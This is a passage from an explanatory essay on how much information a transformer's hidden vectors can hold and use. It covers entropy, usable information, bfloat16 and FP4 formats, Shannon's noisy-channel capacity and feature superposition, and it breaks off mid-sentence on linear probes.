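# How much information a model's internal vectors can hold, and how much the model uses

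## What the vectors are and what capacity can mean

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers called a vector, then revises that list many times before making a prediction. The vectors hold what the model has computed about the text so far. The amount of information a vector has room for is easy to calculate and very large. It is much harder to determine how much information a trained model stores there and, separately, how much of that it later uses.

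### One token through a transformer

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable numbers, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Suppose it receives the text "The invoice is dated 14 March, so we paid it in". A tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. This model's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, according to the settings in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English.

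The last token is "in". The model looks it up in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The row for "in" is a vector of 4,096 numbers learned in training, called the token's *embedding*. This vector would be the same for "in" in any other sentence, so it doesn't yet contain anything about invoices or March.

The vector then goes through 32 *layers*. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of the architecture, each layer makes two additions to it. The attention block comes first. It has 32 parts called heads, and each head compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, gives every position a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. This is how something about "March" can reach the vector for "in". The feed-forward block then works on that one position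 alone: it expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function to them, shrinks the result back to 4,096 and adds it on. Writing $a$ for the attention block's addition and $f$ for the feed-forward block's, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}$$

The running total $h$ is the *hidden vector*, the list of numbers that a transformer holds for one token position at one layer. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point. Its *width*, $d$, is how many numbers it has, here 4,096. A text of twenty tokens has twenty hidden vectors at every layer.

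Because every step is an addition, the last hidden vector is the embedding plus the output of every head and feed-forward block, which in this model makes 1,056 outputs (32 layers with 33 components each). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the running total as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If a head in layer 5 computes that the date is in March, layer 20 can use that fact only if it is somewhere in those 4,096 numbers, mixed in with what other components have added.

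After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by another learned table, the unembedding, to get one score for each of the 128,256 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, perhaps "March" or "April", appends it to the text and starts again. The choice depends only on the vector at the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, about another model with 32 layers and the same width, that the last position is also the only one with access to the whole text, since attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones.

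### Bits, entropy and shared information

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon measured information by the number of possibilities a message rules out. One *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and $N$ relays can store $N$ bits, because together they have $2^N$ states. Choosing among 128,256 equally likely tokens takes $\log_2 128{,}256$ bits, or just under 17.

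Real choices are rarely that even. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty when the options have probabilities $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the next token is "March" with probability one half and "April" or "May" with probability one quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits. Shannon showed that entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, so 17 bits is the maximum for a Llama token, not a typical figure. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 per cent redundant, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. With 26 letters and a space, that leaves about 2.4 bits per character, or a little over nine bits for a token of average length. Counting longer patterns would lower the figure further.

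*Cross-entropy* is the average number of bits needed to encode outcomes using a predictor's probabilities, which may be wrong. Each outcome takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the predictor gave it. If "March" and "April" are equally likely but the model gives them probabilities of three quarters and one quarter, its cross-entropy is about 1.21 bits, while the entropy is 1 bit. For an actual text, we add up the bits for each token that appears. A token to which the model gave a probability of one eighth adds three bits.

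*Mutual information* is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is written $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy left in $Y$ once $X$ is known. A date chosen uniformly at random from the 365 days of a year has an entropy of 8.5 bits. Learning the month leaves 4.9 bits on average, so the mutual information between the month and the date is 3.6 bits.

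### 65,536 bits for a 17-bit token

Llama 3.1 8B stores its numbers in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number. Its hidden vector therefore occupies 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and the token that the vector leads to carries at most 17. The storage would hold about 3,860 tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, do the same sum for a smaller Llama with a width of 2,048 and get 32,768 bits, enough for roughly 1,931 tokens. They divide the size of the vector by the most that one token can carry:

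$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per number and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

Newer models have the same imbalance. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists open models with widths between 2,048 and 6,656 and vocabularies of up to 262,144 tokens. Doubling the vocabulary adds one bit to what a token can carry, while doubling the width doubles the size of the vector. At 16 bits per number, a vector of width 6,656 takes up 106,496 bits, while a token from that model's vocabulary of 202,048 carries fewer than 18 bits. This ratio is the basis for the argument that a model reasoning in vectors would have far more bandwidth than one reasoning in text.

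Some of the gap arises because the last hidden vector has to produce 128,256 probabilities, which take many more bits to write down than the one token drawn from them. Attention at later positions also uses the vectors from the layers below, so the vector for "March" may hold information that matters only forty tokens later.

The vector's size is 65,536 bits, but we can't infer from its size how much information it contains. Shannon made the same distinction for the teletype. A machine with 32 symbols has a capacity of five bits per symbol, but the source that feeds it determines whether it actually sends that much.

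### Four amounts in one small vector

In a hypothetical model, each hidden vector has eight 16-bit numbers, and one of those vectors stores a date, with all 365 days equally likely.

The *nominal capacity* of a vector is its width times the bits per number. A vector of eight 16-bit numbers has a nominal capacity of 128 bits, even if all eight numbers are zero.

Now suppose that rounding and interference from other components blur the numbers, so that later layers can reliably distinguish only four levels of each. Each number then carries two bits, and the vector carries 16. This is the vector's *noise-limited capacity*, the number of bits it can carry reliably despite noise or rounding. It depends on the amount of noise, which researchers have to measure or assume for a real model.

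Suppose the first two numbers, which have sixteen possible combinations, encode the month, and the next three, which have sixty-four, encode the day of the month. The last three numbers are unused. A reader who has learned this code can recover the whole date, which is 8.5 bits of information. The *decodable information* is the number of bits about a specified quantity, here the date, that a specified reader can recover from the vector.

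The model prints only the name of the month. Replacing the three day numbers with those of another day doesn't change its output, but replacing the first two numbers with those of another month does. The *used information* is the information in the vector that changes the model's later computation or output in ordinary operation, and here it amounts to 3.6 bits.

So the same vector holds 128, 16, 8.5 or 3.6 bits, depending on which definition of capacity we use. A claim that a vector "contains" a certain number of bits is hard to assess without knowing which definition it uses.

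Decodable information needs the most care, because it changes with the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and define the usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

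The first term is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with $X$. If the family includes every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information, but a narrower family can give a much smaller value. In the paper's example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans but almost no usable information about them for a reader who cannot break the code.

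The usual reader in work on language models is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. It is easy to store a bit that a linear probe can't recover. Suppose two of the numbers are each +1 or −1 at random, and the stored bit is whether they match. A reader that multiplies the two numbers recovers the bit every time. If a linear probe has to give probabilities and is scored in bits, it can do no better than answer fifty-fifty, so it recovers nothing.

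A transformer's layers are non-linear, so the model may well use information that a linear probe misses. A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use, as with the day of the month, which the probe reads perfectly. Probes normally run on saved copies of the vectors, where they may pick up differences too small to affect later layers. The information a given probe recovers is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model uses.

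Processing a vector can also increase its usable information, as Xu and colleagues show, since decrypting a message makes it readable. Shannon information cannot grow this way, because no calculation on a vector can make the result more informative about the text than the vector was. When a probe scores better on layer 20 than on layer 10, attention may have brought in information from another position, or the information may have been there all along in a form the probe could not read. Usable information is also an average, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the figure for a single case can be negative, which means that the reader would have predicted better by ignoring what it was given.

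### Vectors and weights

What a model knows is mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and then fixed for every text, so none of these amounts measures its knowledge. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) puts the weights of Llama 3 8B at about 16 gigabytes, and the hidden vectors of one layer, for a text of 4,096 tokens, at about 32 megabytes. A single hidden vector is 8 kilobytes, so the weights are about two million times larger. The weights hold general facts, such as that March has 31 days, but the fact that a particular invoice is dated 14 March can only be in the vectors, which the model computes afresh for each text.

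*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) turns this into a bound. The weights carry no information about the current text, so whatever the model can use from that text has to fit in the state it builds while reading. A transformer's state includes what it stores for attention from every earlier position, so it grows with the text. The limit on one hidden vector stays fixed, but a transformer has less need to pack everything into one vector because it can attend to earlier positions.

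Information stored in the weights can make vectors seem to hold more information than they do. Ten bits in a vector are enough to pick out one poem among a thousand. If the model memorised that poem in training, it can then reproduce hundreds of tokens of it, with nearly all of the text coming from the weights.

The amount of information a vector carries also depends on its position in the text. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2 1B, collected the hidden vectors at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token, and estimated their entropy at each layer. The estimate rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, later in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which a layer discards or distorts information. That may be right, but the same curve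 would appear if the vectors had spare capacity and a longer text added little that the layer needed.

### What an explanation may be leaving out

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does from its internal numbers, usually by finding *features*, which are properties of the input that the vectors represent and that a person can recognise. If an analyst explains a hidden vector by saying that it stands for a month, the explanation covers 3.6 bits. That is most of the information the model uses if it uses five bits of the vector, but less than one per cent if it uses five hundred. An upper limit on used information therefore limits how much the explanation can omit. Nominal capacity also provides a limit, but it is so loose that more than 65,000 bits could be missing.

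The worry about omissions is practical. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for the circuit behind a predicted token, the set of components that push the model towards it. Keeping only the circuit did a quarter as much damage at that token as keeping an equally large random set of components, so the circuits matter, but they leave much of the model's work unexplained. Part of the remainder supports tokens that lost to the predicted one. A losing token typically had its own circuit of tens of components and kept most of its push. The paper's remaining possible explanation for the rest is overhead, the work of moving information between layers and keeping the vector organised so that many concepts can share it. If that is correct, some of what a circuit leaves out carries no further conclusions about the text, and counting the missing components would overstate the missing information.

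## Counting the states of a low-precision vector, with and without noise

The nominal capacity of a hidden vector, in bits, is its width times the number of bits used to store each number. This counts every pattern of bits as a separate message. In a working model, rounding and noise make some patterns indistinguishable, and later layers don't use the differences between others. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the number of bits that can be reliably recovered at a given noise level. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, this can range from tens of thousands of bits to a few dozen, depending on the noise.

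### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Neural networks store their numbers in *floating point*, which is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives a power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits after the leading one. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, a standard that several chip and software companies wrote together, give the value of a pattern as

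$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{E - \text{bias}} \times (1 + 2^{-m} M)$$

where $S$, $E$ and $M$ are the three fields read as whole numbers, $m$ is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a constant that makes negative powers possible. When $E$ is zero, a slightly different rule applies, which provides zero itself and a few very small values.

Bfloat16, the format of Llama 3.1 8B, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits with a bias of 127, and seven mantissa bits. The number 5.5 is 1.375 × 2², so its exponent field holds 2 + 127 = 129, and its mantissa field holds 48, because 1.375 is 1 + 48/128. The next larger number bfloat16 can represent is 5.53125, with a mantissa field of 49, so a result of 5.51 rounds to 5.5.

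Smaller formats shorten both the exponent and the mantissa. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, proposed two 8-bit formats. E4M3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, is for weights and the numbers a model computes as it runs, and E5M2 is for the gradients used in training. The 4-bit format FP4 has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign.

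Some bit patterns don't represent usable numbers. Bfloat16 reserves the 256 patterns with its highest exponent for infinities and "not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero. E5M2 reserves eight patterns in the same way. For E4M3, Micikevicius and colleagues dropped infinities and kept only two patterns for invalid results, which raised the largest value from 240 to 448. FP4 has no special values. Each of these formats also has both a positive and a negative zero, so one of its patterns is redundant.

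| Format | Bit patterns | Distinct finite values | Bits for 4,096 numbers, all patterns | Bits for 4,096 numbers, distinct finite values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 65,536 | 65,279 | 65,536 | 65,513 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 256 | 253 | 32,768 | 32,698 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 256 | 247 | 32,768 | 32,557 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 16 | 15 | 16,384 | 16,003 |

The special values hardly change the total. The biggest loss is in FP4, where the second zero alone costs 381 bits.

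A range from 0.5 to 6 is too narrow for most vectors, so 4-bit formats add *shared scales*. In MXFP4, which Rouhani and colleagues specify, each block of 32 numbers has one 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies the whole block. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 128 blocks, so the scales add 1,024 bits, for a total of 17,408 bits, or 4.25 per number. *MXCode* (2026) describes NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, which has a scale for every 16 numbers and takes 18,432 bits for the same vector, or 4.5 per number. Part of the extra storage is redundant, since a block of ones with a scale of two represents the same values as a block of twos with a scale of one.

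The FP8 and FP4 totals usually apply to a temporary copy of the hidden vector. Micikevicius and colleagues mostly converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications to FP8 and left the outputs in a wider format, though one of their tests included the residual connections. Similarly, hardware typically adds up MXFP4 products in 32-bit precision, and the result becomes a 4-bit number again only if a separate step converts it (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *CertiSum*). A model that "runs in FP4" can therefore keep the running total in 16-bit precision while each component multiplies a 4-bit copy of it. The 17,408 bits then limit what one component can take from the vector in that multiplication, but not what the running total stores.

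### Uneven spacing

Bfloat16 has 128 values between any power of two and the next. From 1 to 2 they are 1/128 apart, and from 256 to 512 they are 2 apart, so the rounding error is at most about 0.4 per cent of the number, whatever its size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to keeping a constant number of significant figures. This spacing also lets the patterns cover magnitudes from below $10^{-38}$ to above $10^{38}$, and nearly half of them stand for numbers smaller than 1 in magnitude.

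Networks use little of that range. In *LCT*, which describes a method for compressing a network's numbers without loss, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and rounded to bfloat16 has 10.464 bits of entropy. This is less than the 16 bits used to store it because the eight exponent bits contribute only 2.545 bits of entropy. A vector of 4,096 such numbers, drawn independently, would have about 42,900 bits of entropy.

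Measurements on real models give similar results. In *LEXI* (2026), Sun, Kanani and colleagues recorded the intermediate results of a small model, Jamba-tiny-dev, as it processed about a thousand tokens. The exponents had at most about three bits of entropy and took fewer than 32 distinct values, while the mantissas used their full seven bits. Zhu and colleagues found exponent entropies between 0.63 and 3.91 bits in different parts of a larger model, Nemotron-H-8B. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar figure for model weights, about 2.6 bits per exponent.

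These studies measure the entropy of each number on its own, ignoring how the numbers depend on one another, so the nearly random mantissas don't show that a vector holds thousands of bits of information about the text. For example, each of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding of the token "in" may look like ten bits of randomness, but the vector is one of 128,256 rows in the embedding matrix, so anyone who has the matrix can specify the vector in 17 bits. In deeper layers, if the arithmetic is always carried out in the same way, the text fully determines the vector, so the vector's entropy can't exceed the text's. Twenty tokens from this vocabulary carry at most about 340 bits, far less than any of the totals in the table.

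### What a normalisation layer discards

In the standard "pre-norm" transformer that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* analyses, each component reads a normalised copy of the running total, not the total itself. A common form of this step is RMSNorm, which divides every number by the vector's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned weight $w_i$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = w_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

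RMSNorm divides the hidden vector by its root mean square, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output. A component that takes its input from an RMSNorm therefore receives information about the vector's direction but not its length.

This loss is small. Multiplying a bfloat16 vector by a power of two changes only the exponents, and the format has room for about 250 such multiples, so treating them all as one vector loses about eight bits out of 65,536. The length of the running total still matters, because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

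The effect on the range is larger. Before the learned weights are applied, the average square of the normalised numbers is exactly 1, so none of 4,096 numbers can exceed 64 in magnitude, and the bit patterns for larger values go unused. A component also can't make its message easier to read by scaling up the whole vector, because the next normalisation undoes the scaling. Shannon's formula requires this kind of limit on signal strength.

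### Different patterns with the same effect

Suppose a component adds 0.9 to a number in a hidden vector that is currently 300. Near 300, bfloat16 values are 2 apart, so if the model stores the running total in bfloat16, the sum rounds back to 300 and the addition is lost. If the number were near 1 instead, the model would store the addition almost exactly. How much of a small addition the vector keeps therefore depends on what other components have already added to it.

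Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In an example from a Thinking Machines Lab article, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, but subtracting the large numbers first leaves 0.1. The article also adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. Every number in a hidden vector comes from sums with thousands of terms, so two computations of the same vector can differ in their last bits if they add the terms in different orders.

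Thinking Machines Lab found that such differences arise because a server groups requests from many users into batches of varying size. The batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different numbers because other people's traffic has changed. A common explanation is that the processors in a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but a model that processes the same batch twice produces identical bits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces the variation in another serving program to batch size too.

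Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this matters by asking the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times, always taking the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all thousand texts were the same.

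The 102 identical tokens show that the information that determined those choices survived the changes in the last bits. Where the texts diverge, two continuations were probably almost tied, so a tiny difference was enough to change the choice. After that, the model is continuing different texts, so the later variety can't be used to estimate the noise in a single vector.

Coarser number formats are more sensitive to the order in which numbers are added. Rhyner and colleagues changed that order by splitting Qwen3-8B-Base across four chips instead of two. This altered 18 times as many predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in the finer bfloat16. Chips from different manufacturers also round intermediate results differently, so fixing the order isn't enough to make their results match bit for bit. Rhyner and colleagues instead compute the sums exactly.

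All this variation comes from the system that runs the model, and engineers can remove it. Later layers also map different vectors to the same output, even on perfectly reproducible hardware. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, pointed out that a receiver may turn many signals into one message. An AM radio, for instance, ignores the phase of the carrier wave. Part of Nemotron-H-8B applies a function that sets every negative input to zero and squares the rest, and Zhu and colleagues found that 93 per cent of its outputs were exactly zero. Each of those zeros could have come from any negative number. Information that one component discards may still reach another that reads the same vector, so these losses don't simply add up. At the last layer, though, choosing the most probable token reduces all the possible vectors to 128,256 outcomes.

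### Packing balls into a sphere

Without noise or rounding, the number of dimensions would not limit how much information a vector could hold. Shannon showed that two decimal numbers can be merged into one by alternating their digits, then separated again without error. A single number of unlimited precision could hold any amount of information this way. Real capacity is finite because noise and rounding erase small differences, and Shannon calculated that capacity for the case where the noise is Gaussian.

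Suppose a sender encodes a message in $d$ numbers whose average square is at most $P$, the signal power. On the way to the receiver, each number picks up an independent random error with an average square of $N$, the noise power. The encoded message is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the noise moves it to a nearby point.

In many dimensions, noise moves the point in a random direction but by almost the same distance each time. The 4,096 separate errors average out, so the distance is nearly always within a few per cent of $\sqrt{dN}$. Each message therefore has a ball of about that radius around it, and the received point will almost certainly fall inside. Shannon compared these balls to sharply defined billiard balls. If two of them overlap, the receiver sometimes can't tell which message the sender meant.

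All the received points lie within a larger sphere of radius about $\sqrt{d(P+N)}$, since signal and noise together have power $P+N$. The number of reliable messages can't exceed the number of small balls that would fill this sphere by volume. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so, as Xie writes it out in lecture slides on information theory, the constants cancel and the ratio is

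$$\frac{\left(d(P+N)\right)^{d/2}}{(dN)^{d/2}} = \left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)^{d/2}$$

The logarithm of the number of messages is the capacity in bits:

$$C = \frac{d}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

In the hypothetical eight-number vector, later layers could distinguish four levels of each number, so the vector could hold 16 bits. The formula gives the same result at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.

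The volume argument shows only that no code can exceed the limit. To show that codes can come close, Shannon placed the messages at random points within the sphere allowed by the signal power and had the receiver pick the message nearest to the point that arrived. If the number of messages stays below the limit, the chance that a wrong message lies nearer than the right one approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. Surprisingly, this means errors can become rarer without sending less information per dimension.

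### From 13,600 bits to 29

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, where the typical error is a tenth of the typical number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has a capacity of about 13,600 bits, or 3.3 bits per number. That would be enough for about 800 Llama tokens at 17 bits each. At a ratio of 1, where the noise is as strong as the signal, the capacity is 2,048 bits, or about 120 tokens. At 0.01, it is 29 bits, less than two tokens.

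At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the capacity is half a bit per number, a figure that applies only to the vector as a whole. No single number can be read reliably at that ratio, but two messages that differ slightly in thousands of places are easy to tell apart. Reaching the capacity therefore requires codes that spread each message over many numbers, and the formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many numbers. *Probability of Error for Optimal Codes in a Gaussian Channel* (1959) analyzes codes of a fixed length, where some chance of error remains.

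The formula also assumes that the noise isGaussian, equally strong in every direction and independent of the signal. The noise in a neural network need not meet any of these conditions. Rounding errors, for example, grow with the size of the number being rounded. If some directions are noisier than others, the best code puts more power into the less noisy ones and may not use the noisiest at all. Shannon proved that, of all added noise with a given total power, evenly spread Gaussian noise reduces capacity the most. The formula can therefore underestimate the capacity of a vector whose noise has some other structure, and it is guaranteed to be an upper limit only when its assumptions hold.

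A network may not be able to reach the ceiling. At a ratio of 1, Shannon's random code for this vector would have close to $2^{2048}$ messages, and the receiver would have to find the one nearest to the vector it received. Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist, but it gives no reason to expect that a network would learn one in training, or that a few layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions could decode it.

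A code that is easy to read uses much less than the full capacity. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the sender could put all the power into one of the 4,096 numbers, with the choice of number as the message. That number would be 6.4 times the typical noise, so a reader could pick the largest number and be wrong about one per cent of the time. The message carries 12 bits, less than half of the 29-bit capacity given by the formula.

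Codes close to the ceiling are also fragile. Shannon noted that their errors increase very quickly once the noise rises above the level they were designed for. A model that packed its vectors that tightly might work on one server and fail on another with slightly coarser arithmetic.

The vector's capacity depends on what counts as noise. If the only noise is a single rounding to bfloat16, a rough calculation for Gaussian numbers puts the typical error at one six-hundredth of the typical number. The signal-to-noise power ratio is then about 360,000 and the capacity about 37,800 bits, though this treats rounding errors as if they were Gaussian noise. At the other extreme, an attention head might use only the month of an invoice. Everything else in the vector is then interference for that head, even though other components may depend on it. If the month accounts for one per cent of the vector's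 power and the rest behaves like random noise, the ratio is about 0.01. The capacity is then about 29 bits, still more than the 3.6 bits needed to specify the month.

Engineers can measure the noise on a telephone line by switching off the signal. This doesn't work in a transformer, because most of the interference with one message comes from other messages. The appropriate signal-to-noise ratio depends on which component is reading the vector and how it separates the part it needs from the rest, so finding it requires experiments on the trained model.

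## How many features fit, and how many can be active at once

How much one part of a hidden vector interferes with another depends on how the vector combines them. Most theories assume that the vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \, a_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of features the model has, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the current text, and $a_i$ is that feature's direction, a list of $d$ numbers that is the same for every text. If one feature is "mentions March" and another is "is about a payment", the vector for the invoice sentence contains both directions, added to those of any other features present. The assumption that the model's vectors are sums of this kind is the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes sparsity in its version of the hypothesis, meaning that only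 a few strengths are non-zero for any one text. It compares the set of features to a dictionary, which may be enormous even though describing any one thing takes only a few of its words.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The storage claim is the formula above. The reading claim is that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers gives back $z_i$, at least approximately. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both begin by taking weighted sums, so the next component can use a feature that can be read this way in a single step. A model could satisfy the storage claim without satisfying the reading claim, and the number of features that can be active at once depends heavily on whether the reading claim must also hold.

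### Two features in one number

Vectors of 4,096 numbers can point in at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a very small example in which two yes-or-no features share a single number, with directions +1 and −1. The number is +1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Replacing negative values with zero recovers the first feature, and flipping the sign before doing so recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the number is 0 again. If each feature is independently active in one per cent of texts, this happens in one text in 10,000.

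A purely linear reader does much worse. It can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because it cannot filter out the values that the other feature produces. Superposition therefore works well here only if features are rarely active together and the reader is nonlinear.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Vectors with thousands of numbers can point in very many directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. The *overlap* of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

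Garg and colleagues use a standard argument to count them. Set each number in each direction at random to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Every direction then has length 1, and the overlap of two directions is the average of $d$ random signs, which mostly cancel. For a width of 4,096, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the chance of an overlap larger than some value $\mu$:

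$$P\left(|\langle a_i, a_j \rangle| > \mu\right) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs among $m$ directions. The chance that at least one pair exceeds $\mu$ can't be more than the number of pairs times the chance for a single pair, which is less than $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If that product is below 1, at least one choice of directions keeps every pair within $\mu$. Solving for $m$ shows that this works for

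$$m < e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

With a width of 4,096 and a permitted overlap of 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Doubling the overlap to 0.2 quadruples the exponent, which raises the number of directions to about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

The formula guarantees a minimum number of directions, but for small overlaps that minimum is far too low. At an overlap of 0.05 it gives 12 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones fit. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues include in their survey, limits how small the overlaps can be. In any arrangement of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.0156 or more. That is the typical overlap of random directions, though the largest overlap among a million random ones may be as high as about 0.12.

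These figures count directions, and a vector with $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions to choose from carries just 59 bits if only one feature is active at a time. Carrying more requires activating several features together, but different combinations can add up to the same vector even when the directions are well separated. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When all three are active at equal strength, they add up to zero, which is also the vector when none is active.

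### From active features to bits

If exactly $k$ of $m$ yes-or-no features are active and every combination is equally likely, naming the combination takes

$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k}$$

bits. For a million features with fifty active, this is about 780 bits. That is roughly one per cent of the 65,536 bits of nominal capacity, or as much as 46 Llama tokens at 17 bits each.

The number of active features, $k$, affects this figure far more than the total number of features, $m$. Doubling $m$ adds one bit to the information needed to identify each active feature, or about 50 bits when 50 are active. Doubling $k$ almost doubles the figure.

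| Features | Active at once | Levels of strength | Bits | Share of nominal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 1 (yes or no) | 782 | 1.2% |
| 2 million | 50 | 1 | 832 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 | 1,468 | 2.2% |
| 1 million | 50 | 16 | 982 | 1.5% |
| 1 million | 50 | 65,536 | 1,582 | 2.4% |
| 1 million | 500 | 1 | 6,198 | 9.5% |

A large error in the estimated number of features therefore causes a much smaller error in the number of bits. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a search that found about twelve million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which the researchers who ran the search thought was probably orders of magnitude too few. If fifty features are active at once, a total of twelve million gives about 960 bits, and a total a hundred times larger gives about 1,290.

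An active feature's strength can carry information too. The feature "is about a payment" might be strong in an invoice and weak in a novel that mentions a bill. If each of the $k$ active features can have any of $L$ distinguishable strengths, the total rises by $k \log_2 L$ bits. With sixteen possible strengths, that is four bits per active feature, or 200 bits for fifty features. Using sixteen bits for each strength instead adds 800 bits for fifty features, which slightly more than doubles the original total.

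All of these figures are upper bounds for the chosen $m$ and $k$. Real features tend to occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do, so many combinations are rare and the entropy is lower. For a short text, the entropy of the text sets a tighter limit of at most 340 bits for twenty tokens.

Noise also limits how many active features can be identified from a vector. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the vector can carry 2,048 bits, enough to identify about 145 active features out of a million. At a ratio of 0.01, it can carry 29 bits, enough to identify one feature but not two.

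### Why linear reading is expensive

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a vector must be for a reader to recover every feature's strength to within $\varepsilon$. The strengths lie between −1 and 1, and the reader must succeed on every text in which at most $k$ of them are non-zero.

If the reader may use any method, compressed sensing already supplies the answer. This branch of signal processing reconstructs signals with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. One of its methods, basis pursuit, considers all the sets of strengths that would produce the observed vector and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, a rule that favours sets with few non-zero entries. With suitable directions, it recovers the strengths exactly at a width of order

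$$k \log \frac{m}{k}$$

Up to a constant, this is the number of bits needed to identify the active features. A reader of this kind can therefore get a fixed amount of information from each number in the vector, however many features are active.

Linear readers use one fixed *probe vector* $b_i$ for each feature. Applied to the hidden vector, the probe gives

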